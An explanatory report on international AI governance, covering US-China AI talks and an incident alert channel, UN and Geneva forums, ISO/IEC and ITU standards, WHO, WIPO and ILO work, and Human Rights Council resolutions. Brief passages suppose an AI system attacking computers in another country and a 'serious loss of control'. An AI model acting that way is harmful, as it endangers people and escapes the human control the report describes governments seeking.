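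The US and China resumed talks on AI as part of their trade negotiations, and not in Geneva. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry counted this round as the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The ministry did not count the earlier talks because a different part of each government was now in charge.

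Xi and President Donald Trump adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

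An incident channel is more practical than a general exchange of views. If an AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick message could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But this only works if both sides know when to send one. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each would tell the other.

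*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account linked to state television, addressed the same gap. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations says that time was short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The article suggests that they first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They could then decide which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The last point would be the hardest to agree on, because a government that hides an accident is unlikely to accept a penalty for it.

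On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Their governments described the result differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against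 safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement on them. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Neither Bessent's remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentions the promised expert round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month and reported no session. The round probably did not take place in Shenzhen. The public result is therefore a spoken commitment to human control. It is broader than the Lima commitment, but only the American side has described it as an agreement about military force. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December,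 according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The US and China also still disagree over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The subject took up part of the only meeting in 2024. Leaving it out in September 2026 probably made agreement easier, but China can still raise it if it wants a reason to end the talks.

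### AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, started the AI for Good summit in Geneva in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organisation that runs technology competitions. The ITU still organises it with dozens of other UN bodies, and Switzerland co-convenes it. Attendance grew from several hundred people at the first summit to about 11,000 in July 2025, when it was held at Palexpo, the exhibition centre next to Geneva airport.

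The summit is partly a conference and partly a trade fair. Visitors can hear a minister speak about regulation, watch a start-up competition and try out a robot in the same afternoon. In 2023 the organisers had nine humanoid robots answer questions at a press conference, which attracted more attention than that week's policy discussions. Companies and other sponsors pay for much of the programme, and many also exhibit or speak.

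The ITU has tried to give governments a larger part in its AI for Good summit. It added a day on governance in 2024 and a "governance dialogue" for ministers, regulators and companies in July 2025. The dialogue ended with a statement recording what its co-chairs took from the discussion. Governments do not negotiate such statements line by line, so they are not obliged to defend them or carry them out.

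Critics object that companies have too much influence over an event that carries the UN's name. A company that sponsors a summit on AI's benefits gains a respectable setting for its products, and the organisers have a financial reason to keep it happy. The ITU says the event exists to bring companies, governments and researchers together, because companies build most of the technology and governments need to hear from them. That is a reason to invite companies, but not to rely on their money. Without sponsors, however, the organisers would have to make the summit much smaller or ask member states for funds while those states are cutting UN budgets.

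Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies the harms of AI, planned to criticise the idea of "AI for good" in her keynote at the 2025 AI for Good summit. She said that shortly before the talk, organisers asked her to remove references to Israel and Palestine, replace the word "genocide" with "war crimes", and cut a slide accusing Meta of using pirated data. She gave an edited version and then published her original slides.

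The ITU replied that speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society, but it did not deny asking for changes. UN secretariats are often nervous about accusations made against a member state from their own platform, which may explain the cuts about Israel. It does not explain the cut to the slide about Meta, since UN agencies do not owe companies the same protection. Nobody has shown that Meta or a sponsor asked for that cut, and the organisers may have feared a lawsuit. But they had invited a well-known critic of the industry to give a keynote, so they had reason to expect such criticism.

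### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue has a firmer basis than AI for Good because the UN's member states created it. They promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and set it up through General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote in August 2025. The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, limited both bodies to non-military uses, and scheduled the Dialogue's first session alongside AI for Good. This saved small delegations a second trip, but it also placed the UN's main discussion of AI rules beside a trade fair.

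The session took place at Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN in New York, co-chaired it. Staff from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office supported them, according to the United Nations (2026). The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights.

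More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Few other forums on AI governance have brought together so many governments. AI summits hosted by individual governments have mostly been smaller, and many poorer countries had no say in their agendas.

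#### The scientific panel

On the first day the panel presented a preliminary report. The panel's 40 members, whom the UN selected from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI and now warns about its dangers, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel is supposed to assess existing research each year without telling governments which policies to adopt. The UN's climate panel works under a similar restriction.

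*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the panel found a growing gap between what AI can do and the methods available for managing its risks. The panel was also concerned that regions are regulating AI in increasingly different ways. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), it warned that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality and questioned whether current liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their products.

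Specialists knew these findings before the panel reported them. Bengio already chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers some of the same research and grew out of the first government-led AI summit in 2023. The UN panel's advantage is that the General Assembly appointed it, so a government without its own AI experts can cite the panel's findings without appearing to side with the United States, China or a company.

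#### What the co-chairs concluded

The Dialogue produced a summary under the co-chairs' own responsibility. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity instead of merely gaining access to it.
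- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together because every country belongs to it.

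Almost any government could accept these points, which is useful but also makes them weak. The second comes closest to a demand because it implies that richer countries should pay for something, but it names no amount or donor. The first corrects a common assumption about access to AI. A country that can use a foreign chatbot may still be unable to inspect the system, adapt it to local languages or regulate the company behind it.

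#### The American position

Aneja and Gupta note that the United States stayed away. It objects to the UN's role, not to international discussion of AI as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour.

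The objection exaggerates the powers of the Dialogue, which controls nothing. American officials could reasonably reply that they are resisting an early step, since forums without powers sometimes lead to treaties. Their absence still weakens the Dialogue, because many of the companies it most needs to influence are subject to American law. China takes the opposite view. Three days after the Washington summit, its foreign ministry welcomed talks with the United States but insisted that the UN remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the UN process has no power to restrict Chinese developers.

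#### Civil society's complaints

Many civil society organisations were in Geneva, but they had few chances to question governments directly. On 31 July, the Global Network Initiative published a joint assessment by five coalitions. The coalitions praised the co-chairs but found that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice. They asked for help with visas, more speaking roles in the plenary, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as mass biometric surveillance, and for more attention to AI's environmental costs, but the four areas of convergence include neither.

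The organisers can point to six months of preparation, during which they held consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share. But submissions are easy to collect and ignore, so the organisers' answer would be stronger if the co-chairs showed which proposals had changed the programme or the summary.

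Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, go further, arguing that the Dialogue treated wider access to AI as good in itself and rarely examined which companies or governments were responsible for harm. They also criticise it for barely addressing warfare and domestic surveillance. The General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military matters, which explains the omission of warfare but not of surveillance. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures by AI companies and enforceable limits on what companies and governments may do.

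The Dialogue could not impose these without a new decision by member states, and trying to negotiate them would bring back the disputes that have slowed the weapons talks. It could more easily adopt another proposal, regular regional meetings that help set the agenda, because these need money and staff but no treaty.

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The move will test the coalitions' request about visas, because the US government, which boycotted the first session, will decide who may enter the country to attend.

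### The Geneva AI Summit of June 2027

A few weeks later, on 21 and 22 June 2027, Switzerland will host the fifth in a series of AI summits that governments run outside the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. The series has no treaty, permanent secretariat or formal bidding procedure. A government volunteers and the others accept it. The host then chooses the theme and most of the guests, and writes the first draft of any declaration. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that Geneva would be next.

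This freedom has let each host change the summit's focus. The Bletchley summit concentrated on severe risks from the most advanced models. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing such risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 emphasised investment and public benefit, and the New Delhi summit emphasised development and access. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks regard this shift as a loss of focus. Many governments in Africa and Asia had found the original focus too narrow, because lack of access to AI was a more likely problem for their citizens than loss of control over it.

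The declarations have not become stronger over time. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration gained more than 80 signatures, but that text was about cooperation and access and required very little of its signatories. Switzerland will face the same choice between more signatures and firmer content in any declaration it drafts.

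The Seoul promises suggest another way to get results. Several companies published safety plans afterwards, and outsiders can now compare these plans with what the companies do. But the companies can rewrite the plans when competition makes them inconvenient, and no summit host can stop them. Switzerland could still ask the companies to report in Geneva on what they have kept and changed. This would not require a treaty or unanimous agreement among governments.

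The coalitions that assessed the Global Dialogue want it to be more closely linked to the summit series. This is possible in 2027, when delegates could bring proposals from New York to Geneva within weeks. Switzerland may also find it easier than the UN to persuade American officials to attend. The United States has attended every summit in the series so far, including the Paris summit, whose declaration it rejected.

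## Standards, guidance and human rights work on AI

Several Geneva organisations write documents on AI, including technical standards, health guidance, research on jobs and human rights resolutions. Companies, regulators and courts can use these documents whether or not a summit succeeds. Almost none are binding. The main exception is a labour convention of June 2026.

### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

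The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, are associations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. The American member, ANSI, is a private organisation, while China's is a government agency. In 2017 ISO and the IEC created a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and ANSI provides its secretariat, according to ISO. An archived ISO page lists 31 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 16 observers as of December 2020.

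The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct problems it finds. The standard applies equally to a bank and a hospital, so it does not set a minimum accuracy for models.

Work on a standard begins with a proposal, which usually includes an outline and a suggested editor. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 requested a twelve-week ballot on a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems, and supported an Indian editor. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a proposal, and normally at least five must promise to provide experts. This requirement stops the committee from taking on projects that members like but will not work on.

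Experts then write a working draft, and national bodies send comments on successive committee drafts. When the members broadly agree, the text becomes a Draft International Standard, on which all ISO and IEC members may vote. Some national bodies also consult the public. The British body took comments on 42001 until about the start of 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub.

A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The same thresholds apply to the final draft. Members voted on the final draft of 42001 from 6 October to 1 December 2023. On its cover, ISO/IEC (2023) reminded them that national regulations might one day refer to the text. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

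Unlike in the weapons talks, one country cannot block a standard. When France objected to a decision on another SC 42 project in October 2024, the committee recorded the objection and appointed a Korean editor anyway.

### Certification and use in regulation

Companies hire private auditors, not ISO, to certify them, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors' competence. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these auditors. It had passed its draft ballot by October 2024, according to ISO/IEC, and was published in 2025. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some of their services. A certificate shows that auditors found the required procedures in place, but a company could follow those procedures carefully and still release a harmful product.

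Governments can give a voluntary standard legal effect by referring to it. World Trade Organization rules encourage this by directing members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks a company could follow to help show that it had managed its risks responsibly.

The European Union has been more selective. European standards bodies adopted 42001 unchanged, and SIST published the Slovenian edition, *Information technology*, in May 2026. But adoption alone does not create a presumption that companies using the standard comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must also list the standard in the EU's official journal. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Commission's research centre explained that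 existing international standards focus on risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The European bodies therefore began writing a separate standard for the Act.

### How the ITU approves a Recommendation

The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that organizes AI for Good, has 194 member states and calls its standards Recommendations. Companies and universities can join its technical work without going through a national body.

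| | ISO and IEC | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Experts nominated by national bodies, many from companies | Governments, companies and universities |
| Who decides | National bodies, one vote each | Members by agreement, with governments decisive in disputes |
| Who pays | National bodies' dues, sales of standards, experts' employers | Governments' contributions and members' fees |
| Usual approval | Two thirds in favour, at most a quarter against | Four weeks for comments, then approval if no substantive problem remains |

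Most technical Recommendations take the quick route in the table, including an early one on AI from 2019, which describes how to build machine learning into telephone networks. If comments remain unresolved, the text can return to a meeting of the responsible study group, where it fails if more than one member state opposes it.

The ITU has a slower procedure for Recommendations with policy or regulatory consequences. It formally consults governments, and a single member state at the final meeting can block approval. The choice of procedure matters for AI because a specification that an engineer may see as purely technical, such as one for facial recognition cameras, also affects how easily police can follow someone through a city.

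### Disputes over influence and rights

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and critics feared they would end up buying equipment designed around Chinese products. The companies could answer that anyone may propose a standard and nobody has to use it. The quick procedure relies on other members to read drafts and object, and Chinese companies have gained influence at the ITU partly because many Western competitors prefer to do their standards work elsewhere.

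This concern is weaker for SC 42. Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks noted in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) that the committee held its first meeting in Beijing and that its chair worked for Huawei. A chair can influence the agenda and the pace of work but cannot decide the result of a ballot, in which China has one vote like every other member. The committee's secretariat is American.

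Company influence is harder to limit through voting rules, because companies employ many of the people who write the drafts. ISO does not pay experts, so someone else must fund months of work and several trips a year. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies and consultancies employed 55% of the 143 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. AI engineers' knowledge of what is feasible is a good reason to include them, but it does not justify leaving decisions about what discrimination or surveillance is acceptable mainly to their employers.

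Such choices do come up in SC 42, whose projects, as listed by ISO, include a draft standard on AI-enhanced "nudging", the use of software to steer people's decisions. In 2023 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) told the Human Rights Council that cost, technical complexity and restricted access to documents kept many human rights experts out of standards bodies. The final text of 42001 also costs about CHF 200 to read.

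### Joint work by the ITU, ISO and the IEC

The three organisations' work overlaps, and a small company or a developing country can struggle to learn which AI standards exist. In July 2025 they and other standards bodies launched a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. The database helps people find standards, but they still have to decide which of two competing ones to use.

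In December 2025 the three organisations held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in response to the UN's Global Digital Compact. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), the resulting Seoul Statement commits the organisations to consider social as well as technical questions and to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights. They also promised broader participation and more training.

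The ITU's standards director used *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) to present the statement to the agency's advisory group on standardisation in January 2026. The statement changed no voting rules and created no fund for civil society experts. A travel fund would probably do more for participation than another declaration, and would cost little compared with a summit.

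### Health guidance from the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* in June 2021, after a panel of outside experts worked on it for about two years. Under its six principles, developers and health services should protect patients' autonomy, promote safety and the public interest, make systems understandable, assign responsibility, include everyone fairly, and keep systems responsive and sustainable. The WHO's secretariat issued the guidance without a vote by member states. This made it quicker to produce, but no government has promised to follow it.

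The principles came out before chatbots were in wide use. In January 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other kinds of data. It covers five uses: diagnosis and care, patients' own questions, paperwork, training of health workers, and research. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations, including that governments have a regulator assess models meant for health care and require independent audits after release. The WHO also warned of "automation bias", doctors' tendency to overlook errors because they trust the machine.

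The main audience is health ministries and medical regulators, especially in countries without AI specialists. A ministry can turn the list into conditions for buying software. General-purpose models are harder to regulate because patients ask them for medical advice even when the developer has never presented them as medical products. The WHO launched its own chatbot, Sarah, in April 2024 to give advice on healthy living, and Bloomberg soon reported that it gave some wrong answers.

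### WIPO's conversation on intellectual property

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) began a series of open meetings on AI in September 2019. After the first meeting, it published an issues paper and received more than 250 comments. The meetings, now called the WIPO Conversation, bring together governments, companies, artists and lawyers. Topics have included whether an AI system can be an inventor, whether developers may train models on copyrighted works, and who owns what a model produces.

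The Conversation has produced no rules because WIPO's secretariat set it up as a forum and gave it no mandate to negotiate. Formal proposals belong in WIPO's standing committees, where governments usually work by consensus. Their laws on AI training already differ. Japan allows training on copyrighted works fairly freely, the EU lets rights holders opt out of commercial training, and the United States has left much of the question to its courts. Countries also differ on whether AI output can be copyrighted. The US Copyright Office requires human authorship, while a Beijing court in 2023 recognised copyright in an image a user had made with an AI model.

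WIPO can still make treaties, and its members adopted two in 2024, one on genetic resources and one on industrial designs. But the genetic resources treaty took about 25 years from proposal to adoption. At that pace, a treaty on AI training would arrive long after courts and licensing deals had largely decided who gets paid. A discussion forum suits governments that want to see how each other's experiments turn out first, but it suits authors less well because developers can continue training while the discussion goes on.

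WIPO's research is probably more widely used than the Conversation's summaries. WIPO's 2024 report on generative AI patents counted about 54,000 inventions between 2014 and 2023, of which more than 38,000 came from China. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, but they give governments a common set of figures.

### The ILO's index of exposed jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has published some of the most cited estimates of how AI may affect work. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues, working with Poland's research institute NASK, refined an index that the ILO first issued in 2023. That version relied on an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do.

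The researchers based the new index on almost 30,000 tasks in Poland's detailed classification of occupations. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate tasks in their own field and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the scores and discussed disagreements. The researchers then used an AI model, guided by these human judgements, to score the remaining tasks and apply the results to the international classification of jobs.

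The researchers measured the average score of each occupation's tasks and how much those scores vary. A higher average means more exposure, and jobs in which AI could do nearly all the tasks fall into the highest of four exposure groups. A person will probably still be needed in jobs where AI could do some tasks well and others badly.

| Share of employment | Women and men together | Women | Men |
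|---|---|---|---|
| Some exposure, worldwide | 25% | – | – |
| Some exposure, high-income countries | 34% | – | – |
| Some exposure, low-income countries | 11% | – | – |
| Highest exposure, worldwide | 3.3% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Highest exposure, high-income countries | – | 9.6% | 3.5% |

Clerical work is the most exposed, which largely explains the gap between women and men. The figures do not predict job losses. An employer may find AI too expensive or unreliable, use it to serve more customers with the same staff, or keep a worker for the tasks that remain. The ILO considers jobs more likely to change than to disappear. But a job that survives may pay less or need fewer people, and the index cannot measure either effect. The index also relies on Polish workers' views, although the same occupation can involve different tasks in Poland and Kenya. The scores reflect what AI could do when the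 team collected them, so they will understate exposure as models improve.

### The platform work convention

Besides doing research, the ILO adopts treaties, called conventions, at its annual conference. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote individually. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, from the American employment law firm Littler, gives 38 abstentions and notes that the United States voted against.

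The convention covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates work. Countries that ratify it must make platforms tell workers about such systems. Workers seriously harmed by an automated decision can ask for a written explanation. For decisions such as withholding pay or closing an account, they can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement", as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* explains.

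The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, opposed a prescriptive binding convention for fast-changing parts of the economy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. The final text leaves governments considerable freedom. Bot Populi, an online publication on technology and society, notes that platforms need not disclose the goals built into their algorithms or the types of data they use. The convention also omits several transparency provisions from a draft Recommendation. These gaps weaken the right to an explanation, because workers who do not know what a system measures will find its decisions hard to challenge.

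The convention also covers only platform work, so a warehouse employee may be managed by very similar software but gain nothing from it. The preliminary analysis *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)* acknowledges significant compromises but describes the convention as a binding basis for national laws. Governments must now decide whether to ratify it, as Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes. Until they ratify it, the convention gives drivers no right they can use in court, despite the large majority in Geneva.

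### How the Human Rights Council adopts resolutions

Any UN member can propose a resolution in the Human Rights Council, but only the Council's elected members can vote. The sponsors circulate a draft, hold open negotiations on it and then submit it. Other states can propose amendments. If a member requests a vote, the resolution needs a majority, not counting abstentions.

The Human Rights Council adopted 83 of 103 texts without a vote over its three sessions from September 2025 to July 2026, according to counts in the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council* and its reports on the 61st and 62nd sessions. At the 62nd session, states submitted 20 written amendments, of which the Council rejected nine and their sponsors withdrew the other 11. Opponents of a resolution know that they can lose a vote, so they have a reason to bargain over wording. The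 resolution's sponsors often accept softer language because unanimous support makes it harder to dismiss.

The UN Human Rights Council dealt with AI in resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, passed without a vote. In July 2026 the Council warned in a resolution on disinformation that generative AI makes convincing falsehoods faster to produce, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. On 5 October the Council adopted a Chinese proposal on accessibility that also covers AI, as People's Daily Online's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) reports.

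The Council adopted the first detailed resolution devoted to AI alone, Resolution 63/15, on 6 October 2026, again without a vote. Bangladesh led the sponsors. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, stresses the resolution's demand that a few actors should not hold most of the technical capacity. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI and asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules. It also supports human oversight, remedies for people harmed by AI, and access to open models for developing countries, according to the legal scholar Yuval Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

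Shany welcomes the text but thinks it has several shortcomings. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups regret that the text includes too little on AI-enabled surveillance and freedom of assembly. Many governments buy or use surveillance technology, so the sponsors might have lost their unanimity if the language had been stronger.

A resolution does not bind states, although many of the rights it refers to come from treaties that do. The Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, objects more broadly that the Council keeps producing new texts and gives too little attention to carrying out old ones. This is a fair warning for AI, where rules on privacy and discrimination already cover many abuses. The Council also depends on independent experts such as Christof Heyns, who brought autonomous weapons to its attention. ISHR reports that savings have reduced resources for about a quarter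 of the expert mandates on particular themes.

### OHCHR and companies' duties

Human rights treaties bind states, so for companies OHCHR relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should look for harm that their products or business partners may cause, prevent or reduce it, and help to repair it. Since 2019 OHCHR's B-Tech project has worked with technology companies and others on applying the principles, including to generative AI. Companies take part voluntarily, and OHCHR has no power to inspect or fine them.

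The office has given governments bolder advice. In 2021 it called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. A June 2026 report recommends that states keep AI out of policing, border control, welfare and military uses where they cannot sufficiently reduce the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. It also recommends independent human rights assessments when governments buy AI, and limits on companies' use of trade secrets to block court cases. Public purchasing may be the most practical of these tools, because a government can write conditions into a contract without waiting for a new law or treaty.

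On 7 September 2026 the head of the office, Volker Türk, called for international "red lines" and independent verification of AI safety. He also promised to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks immediately, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The companies are free to ignore such a letter. Governments have been negotiating in Geneva since 2014 over a binding treaty on business and human rights, but the home states of the largest AI companies have shown little enthusiasm for it.
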